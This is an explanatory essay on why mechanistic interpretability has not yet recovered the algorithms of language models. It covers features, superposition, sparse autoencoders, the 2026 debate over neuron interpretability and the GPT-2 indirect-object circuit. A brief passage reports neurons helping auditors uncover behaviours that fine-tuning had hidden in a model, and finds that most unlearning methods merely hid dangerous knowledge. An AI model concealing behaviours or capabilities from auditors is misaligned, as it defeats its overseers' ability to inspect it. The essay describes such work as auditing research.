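# Why interpretability has not yet recovered the algorithms of large language models

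## What does it mean to know the algorithm inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a trained network and try to work out what they represent and how the network uses them. Their main subject today is the large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a model's architecture, training text and scoring rule, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Any method the model has for adding two numbers or finding the subject of a sentence develops during this process, without anyone writing it down.

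Researchers have found internal signals that track recognisable concepts, and have traced some of the paths by which these signals affect particular outputs. But they have not written down the whole algorithm of any large model in a form that a person can check and use to predict what the model will do next. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude that current explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

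### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers set during training, and all later steps are arithmetic on vectors.

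Suppose a small transformer reads a four-digit year as two tokens of two digits each, so that 1996 becomes "19" and "96". It then predicts the next token, which is either "leap" or "common".

The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, a picture that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h is the stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

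h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added to it, so researchers can ask how much any one component contributed.

Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, giving a query, a key and a value. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the query as a request for information, the key as an advertisement of what a position offers, and the value as the content sent if the two match. The head scores each match by a dot product, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In the leap-year network, a head at "96" could retrieve information about the earlier "19".

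The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each hidden unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function σ, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's output, a single number for each token. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

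After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training lowers this loss by repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters. Any procedure that gives the correct tokens the same probabilities has the same loss, however it computes them.

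### Features, circuits and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers its components produce on a given input. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in those activations. In the leap-year network, "divisible by 4" would be a feature if the vectors for 00, 04, 08, ..., 96 all had a component along some direction that the vectors for other numbers lacked. Researchers prefer directions to single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they have built tools such as sparse autoencoders to find them. Neurons and heads are built into the network, but researchers have to infer its features, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

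A circuit is a set of connected components (features, neurons or attention heads) that together produce a particular behaviour. Here the circuit might consist of the MLP that writes the "divisible by 4" direction and the connection through which that direction raises the probability of "leap".

Researchers intervene on such parts to test whether the network uses them. Ablation removes an activation, for example by setting it to zero; patching replaces it with the activation recorded on a different input. If ablating the feature on 1996 changes the answer to "common", and patching it from 1996 into a run on 1997 changes that answer to "leap", then the network uses the feature, at least for those years. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers first asked whether a network encodes a property, then whether a component causes a behaviour,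 and now ask what precise algorithm connects input to behaviour. The leap-year researchers have good answers to the first two questions but do not yet have the algorithm.

### Three procedures that pass the same test

If the researchers test the network on every year from 1901 to 2099 and it gets all 199 right, at least three procedures would produce those answers.

The network may follow a short rule and answer "leap" if the last two digits are divisible by 4. It may follow the full Gregorian rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. With two-digit tokens, the full rule takes an extra step. When the second token is "00", a head fetches the first token, and the network answers "leap" only if that token is divisible by 4. Or the network may have memorised a table of the 199 years and answer "common" for any year not in it.

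| Year | Short rule | Full rule | Memorised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (tested) | leap | leap | leap |
| 2000 (tested) | leap | leap | leap |
| 1900 (new) | leap | common | common |
| 2400 (new) | leap | leap | common |

Telling all three apart requires testing both 1900 and 2400, because only the short rule wrongly gives "leap" for 1900, and only the table wrongly gives "common" for 2400.

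Neither the feature nor the circuit is enough to identify the algorithm. Between 1901 and 2099 the leap years are exactly the years divisible by 4, so a direction that is active on those 49 years could mean either "divisible by 4" or "listed as leap". In a network with the full rule, the head that fetches the century affects the answer for only one tested year, 2000. Barez and colleagues describe one common kind of circuit search, which succeeds if it finds a small set of components that recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset. A circuit without the century head would recover at least 198 of the 199 answers, which would satisfy most researchers, but it would lack the component that matters for 1900.

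Russin and colleagues retell the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. A speaker might understand the language by combining the meanings of names and predicates, or might have learned a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. Nobody could tell which by testing the speaker on those hundred sentences. Evans proposed teaching the speaker one sentence with a new name, then checking whether the speaker understood that name with other predicates. He allowed that one could also, in principle, examine the speaker's internal states. Researchers can do this in practice with a neural network, because they can read every activation.

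### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr found the same gap between knowing the parts and knowing the procedure in the study of sight. Physiologists had found cells in the visual system that respond to edges, and some that seemed to respond to hands. In *Vision* (1982), Marr pointed out that anyone who understood such a cell should be able to write a program that does the same thing, and that finding the hand-detectors had brought nobody closer to writing one.

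Marr used a cash register to explain the separation of levels that, on this view, was missing. The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds, because the rules we expect of a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) are the rules that define addition. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and which algorithm it uses on them, such as adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be cogs, transistors or a child with a pencil.

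For the leap-year network, the top level is the mapping from years to "leap" or "common", together with the reason for it, which is that 97 leap years in every 400 keep the calendar in step with the seasons. The middle level is the procedure. The bottom level is the parameters and activations, and below them the chips. Different procedures can compute the same mapping. One could divide the whole year by 4, 100 and 400, or look at the last two digits and, if those are 00, at the first two, and get the same answer for every year. Marr also noted that the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation, and the second method clearly suits a network that receives years as pairs of digits.

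When two algorithms behave differently, the difference is often in how they fail. Marr observed that different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio replaced their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes with a second one, mainly because of evidence from experiments on human perception. Their theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same. Similarly, a wrong answer for the year 1900 is better evidence about the procedure than a hundred right answers for other years.

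Authors disagree about where circuits belong in this scheme. Keller and Eisenmann place the study of single neurons at the level of implementation and circuit analysis at the level of algorithms. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, place both features and operations at the middle level, with features as the representations and operations as the algorithm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as strongest at the implementation level. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, contrast algorithmic understanding with the exploratory study of "low-level circuit mechanisms", and find that few studies address the algorithms themselves and that their results are fragmented.

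This disagreement is partly about words. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) set out an earlier version of the scheme with four levels. The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, was the one "at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms", which is a fair description of a circuit. But the disagreement is also about substance. A diagram showing that the "divisible by 4" feature feeds the output gives only a connection and a label for one part. To describe an algorithm, it would also have to specify what each part passes on, under what conditions, and what happens when the second token is "00".

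### Two demands on a description

An algorithm is usually defined, as in Eberle and colleagues, as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. By that definition, researchers have had the algorithm of every open model since its release, because the parameters and the sequence of matrix multiplications are a finite set of rules. Davies and Khakzar rightly call this a trivial application of Marr's levels. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* similarly argues that all the numbers together do not explain the model, and that nobody can use them to work out how it will respond to a new prompt. Running the model would show the response, but Marr had already objected to early artificial intelligence programs because running them was often the only way to learn whether they would handle a given case.

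An algorithm-level description of a network states the steps and intermediate quantities by which the network turns inputs into outputs, and it is general enough to cover inputs that nobody has examined. To be useful to people, it should be human-verifiable, meaning that a person can check it against the network. It should also be predictive, meaning that people can use it to work out in advance what the network will do on new inputs or after a change to its parts, including where it will go wrong. For example, if a network treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, the correct description predicts that the network will wrongly classify 1900 as one.

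A description of a network can be easy to verify and still not predict the network's answers to new inputs. For a network that classifies years as leap or common, one such description is "On 1996 the feature was active, and removing it changed the answer to 'common'." Any researcher with the network can verify this by repeating the experiment, but it doesn't predict the answer for 1900. A description can also predict well without giving steps that a person could compare with the network's parts. Suppose a second neural network, trained to forecast the first one's answers, gets 1900 and 2400 right. The only reason to trust its forecast for 3000 would be that its earlier forecasts were correct.

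A short rule predicts every answer the table network gives: "leap" for multiples of 4 from 1901 to 2099, "common" for everything else. But the rule is false as an account of the network's steps, because the network does no division. Interventions reveal the error. Deleting the stored entry for 1996 changes only the answer for 1996, whereas damaging a real divisibility test would change the answers for dozens of years together. Researchers therefore want explanations to predict the effects of interventions as well as the answers to inputs, and have developed formal tests that compare the changes an explanation predicts with those that occur in the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify mechanistic explanations or compare one with another.

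### The open question

Some mechanisms in language models have short descriptions. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves what came after them, so that the model can predict the same continuation. This description takes one sentence and applies even to text on which no one has tested the model. Russin and colleagues describe induction heads, then call it an important open question whether the mechanisms that language models learn "will all afford these kinds of succinct algorithmic descriptions".

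The difficulty lies in "all" and "succinct". Leap years are easy to describe succinctly because the calendar is regular, so even a memorised table of them has a short summary. The capitals of the world's countries have no such regularity. A network that has stored them may look them up by a mechanism that can be described in a sentence, but describing its answers takes one line per country. A network may also use intermediate quantities for which people have no words. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that form a coherent, reusable unit inside a network yet have no natural human description. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that neural networks admit a human-understandable, mechanistic description. That belief has held up well for induction heads. How much of a large model resembles an induction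 head, and how much resembles a list of capitals or something stranger, is an empirical question.

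## What does finding interpretable features and neurons establish?

An algorithm-level description of a network has to name its intermediate quantities. Neurons would be the most convenient units to name, because the architecture already keeps them separate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, quoted in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*) describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. In such a network, researchers could label every neuron once and then read the intermediate quantities from the activations.

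In real networks, one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A researcher can't tell from that neuron's activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A case with two neurons and three features shows how this could work. Suppose the neurons' outputs can be positive or negative, and the features point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

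a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and turning negative results into zero. If only a is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer reads 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are both present, it reads 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both come out at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the layer reads 0 for all three. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Most concepts are absent from most text, so a language model could make good use of it. A space with thousands of dimensions can also hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with only slight overlaps between the directions.

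Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial features. Once the features were sparse enough, the networks learned to represent them in superposition, in arrangements that included triangles and pentagons. This showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not that it explains the polysemantic neurons in large models.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one explanation for it, and describes several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is a rotation, where two features lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the space of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and a later layer can read the features without interference.

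Earlier evidence on whether single neurons in language models represent single features was mixed. Researchers looked for more than 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using classifiers that could draw on only a few neurons. In early layers, they found that combinations of neurons represented many features, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to one higher-level feature of the context.

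### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers have to infer their directions from the activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features. Let x be an activation vector with d numbers, and let the dictionary have m entries, usually many more than d.

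An encoder first turns x into a code z with one number for each entry:

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. After training, nearly all the numbers in z are zero for any given token, which is what makes the code sparse. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code:

x̂ = W_d z + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one dictionary entry, and z specifies how much of each direction to add. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b and b_e to lower this loss:

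L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises heavy use of the dictionary. Researchers fix each column's length at 1 because training could otherwise shrink the numbers in z and lengthen the columns to compensate. They also choose λ. At λ = 0 nothing pushes the code to be sparse, and a high λ gives sparse codes that reconstruct x badly.

In the two-neuron example, the neurons represent feature b by the outputs −0.5 and 0.87, whose sizes add up to 1.37. A dictionary with entries along a, b and c represents it by a single 1. The penalty is lower for this dictionary, so training can recover three directions from two neurons without anyone naming the features first.

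Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is most active, write a label for it, and often test the label by adding the direction to the model's activations and watching the output. But the loss contains only x and its reconstruction. It doesn't refer to what the model's later layers do with x, so training favours directions that summarise the activations economically, whether or not the model computes with them. (Transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, partly address this.)

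Researchers quickly scaled the method up. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a one-layer model and had a person score its neurons and features out of 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 that year. In an information sheet, Anthropic presents dictionaries as a way to work out, "to some limited degree", what models are thinking. Work on dictionaries continues, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

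### What the dictionaries miss

Even very large dictionaries lack features for some of the information the model can produce. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the dictionary with 34 million entries.

To measure the overall shortfall, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that the usual measure, "loss recovered", understates the damage. It compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the reconstruction and to 13 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction adds 1 to the loss instead of 11, so the dictionary has recovered 10 of the 11 units,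 or 91%. But loss falls more and more slowly during training, so a model with a loss of 3 may have had only a small fraction of the training needed to reach a loss of 2.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore asked how much training compute would produce a model as weak as the damaged one. Extrapolating from published curves relating loss to compute, he estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer typically left the performance of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, basically agreed with the criticism, and the OpenAI paper had itself estimated that the remaining performance matched a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind,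 thought dictionaries could be useful despite such losses, but added that the field did not know how to evaluate their quality.

Even a low loss wouldn't show that a dictionary's entries are the model's own variables. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Different runs shared only about 30% of their features. If a dictionary were an inventory of what the model represents, nearly all its entries should reappear in every run. Each of the other features may still pick out a real pattern in the activations, but the result suggests that one run finds only a sample of the many possible patterns.

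Some of those patterns may come mostly from the text rather than from anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the problem to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The error came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can also give plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random.

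Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that dictionaries for random transformers got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained ones. This can happen because a random network still receives real text and turns each token into a distinctive vector, so a dictionary can find a direction for "Paris" in a network that has learned nothing about Paris. To credit a feature to training, researchers therefore need to show that it does better than the features of an untrained network.

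In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. It worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Classifiers restricted to a few dictionary features did clearly worse on these new kinds. So the activations contained a direction that tracked harmful intent well, and the dictionary had either missed it or split it among many features.

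There may be a deeper problem that better training would not fix. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. The vector for "elephant" is a mixture of these attributes. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that work out whether a person with allergies should worry read the furriness direction. A researcher can write the activations as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding the two sums would count everything twice. The allergy circuit appears to have a thousand small inputs if the dictionary consists of animals, and the elephant lookup appears to have fifty if it consists of attributes.

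One commenter replied that the attributes are the true units, because nothing in this model represents an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that calling attributes the units wouldn't make the elephant circuit any easier to recognise. If real models are like his example, researchers can find directions that the model uses even though no single list of features makes all its computations look simple. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

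### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He had helped establish the opposite view, and much of the essay reinterprets his own earlier evidence.

That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each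 kind. If having too few neurons causes superposition, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, found a car feature that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would read the car feature back out. Cammarata now finds that nothing in the network reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure.

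He explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something adjacent, and then to something adjacent to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

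For language models, his main figure concerns neuron poles. In many current models a neuron computes

s = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where h is the vector the neuron receives, g and u are learned, and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises in step with large positive ones. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, u · h determines whether s is positive or negative. Because s scales the fixed vector w that the neuron adds to the residual stream, the neuron can push the stream towards w or away from it. Cammarata counts these two directions as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

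In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the increase since then to better tools and more modern models, but some of it must come from how he counts. He counts a neuron that does a different job at each pole as two clean poles, whereas an older study would have recorded one polysemantic neuron. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He advises readers to treat the score as a rough guide, and says he included it mainly because early reviewers wanted a number.

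### Testing the claim on a language model

Cammarata and four colleagues followed with measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

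Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

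Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

In the detection test, another model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. If a neuron fires on only some mentions of Colorado, the description "Colorado" is enough to tell those passages from random ones, but it doesn't explain why the neuron doesn't fire on the other mentions.

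Simulation is harder, because it requires predicting how strong the activation is at each token. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations guessed from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the most damage the method could have undone. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and the method could undo at most 8, a score of 73% would mean that the guesses undid about 5.8.

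The third test comes closest to prediction in the full sense. Agents used the descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to produce this result. However, they predict the activation of a single neuron rather than the model's answer.

The 2.9% is also an average, so the errors on rare inputs could be much larger. If the original loss were 2, the rise would be 0.058. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or a rise of 5 on one token in 86 and no change on the rest. The second case is much worse for anyone who wants to know where a model will fail.

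### The replies

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the claim that neurons are sparse. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with model size in every family of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), though the size of the increase varied considerably.

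| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect description that took five seconds to read, reading them all would take about 400 hours for a single token. Neurons can therefore be "clean" in the sense that each is easy to describe, but not in the sense that a person can follow all the ones in use. A particular prediction may depend on far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traces circuits through them.

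inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not yet include this check for Goodfire's model. The explanation may not apply there, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on the token.

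Other researchers objected that Cammarata's conclusion was too broad. MIT Technology Review published several responses on 19 October 2026, three weeks before the measurements by Tigges and colleagues appeared. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the article, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

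The November results address part of Potts's complaint, because they replace a hunch with tests that the descriptions could have failed. They do less to address Hilton's. His 0.01% is about how much of the model's working researchers can explain, while Cammarata's 90% is about how many parts have one main job, so both could be roughly right. Researchers could know the main job of every part and still not know how the parts work together to produce the model's output.

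*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also finds evidence against neurons. In the image model AlexNet, they give less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, though, and Cammarata claims that early architectures caused much of the mess. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* is harder to set aside because it studies Gemma and Llama models. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully achieve both an accurate account of the activations and stability across different texts, and proposes units called atoms instead.

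### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the text that makes it fire. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead studied what each neuron contributes, by reading its output vector with the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a way to find which concepts are present partway through a model's layers. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes at a layer affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and built an improved version. The readings are therefore an imperfect record of what a vector represents in the model.

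One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about password cracking and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. They also find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which makes neurons easier to compare across the model.

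The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This can help show which concepts a model uses when it recalls a fact. However, no single neuron's label explains the recall, which is the problem of combination that Cammarata left open.

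The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful. It picks out neurons that fire on harmful text and uses them as detectors, without training anything. These neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found the same weakness in dictionary features. Neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it. Each of these uses requires a researcher to find a few relevant parts of the model, but not to know its whole procedure.

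### From labelled parts to a procedure

Goodfire's results also depend on which texts the researchers examined. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people originally wanted interpretability so they could anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the descriptions need testing on unusual inputs. The post suggests gibberish, prompts designed to defeat safety training, strange tokens that make models behave erratically, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

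Labels that held up on all these texts would still leave out how the parts combine. In the leap-year network, suppose researchers find two features and label both perfectly. D is 1 when the last two digits are divisible by 4, and otherwise 0. E is 1 when the year ends in 00 but is not divisible by 400, and otherwise 0. The network answers "leap" when this score is positive:

score = D − kE − 0.5

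The number k is the strength of the connection from E to the output. If k is 1, the score for 1900 is −0.5 and the network correctly answers "common". If k is 0.2, the score is 0.3 and the network answers "leap". The two networks have the same features with the same labels, and both features are active on 1900 in each network. They also give the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, because E is zero for those years. The rule a network follows depends on k, so identifying its features is not enough to determine the rule.

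## What does tracing a circuit establish?

Researchers trace circuits to find the connections that a list of labelled features leaves out. They pick a behaviour, look for the components that produce it, and try to work out what each component passes to the next.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. A person could solve it in three steps: list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

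The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

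Wang and colleagues looked for the components responsible using a form of patching called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, none repeated. Then they took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from that head to the final logits. If the logit difference fell, what the head sent along that route mattered. They first found the heads that act directly on the output, then looked for the heads that act on those, and so worked backwards to the names. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

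| Class of head | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that copy to detect the same repetition |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
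| Name mover | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the researchers remove the name movers |

Some of these descriptions have strong support. To test whether the name movers copy names, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name was repeated and where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. Later work with sparse autoencoders found that, instead of this position, the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". In a phrase like "Mary and John", the first name is also the one before "and", so both descriptions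 fit.

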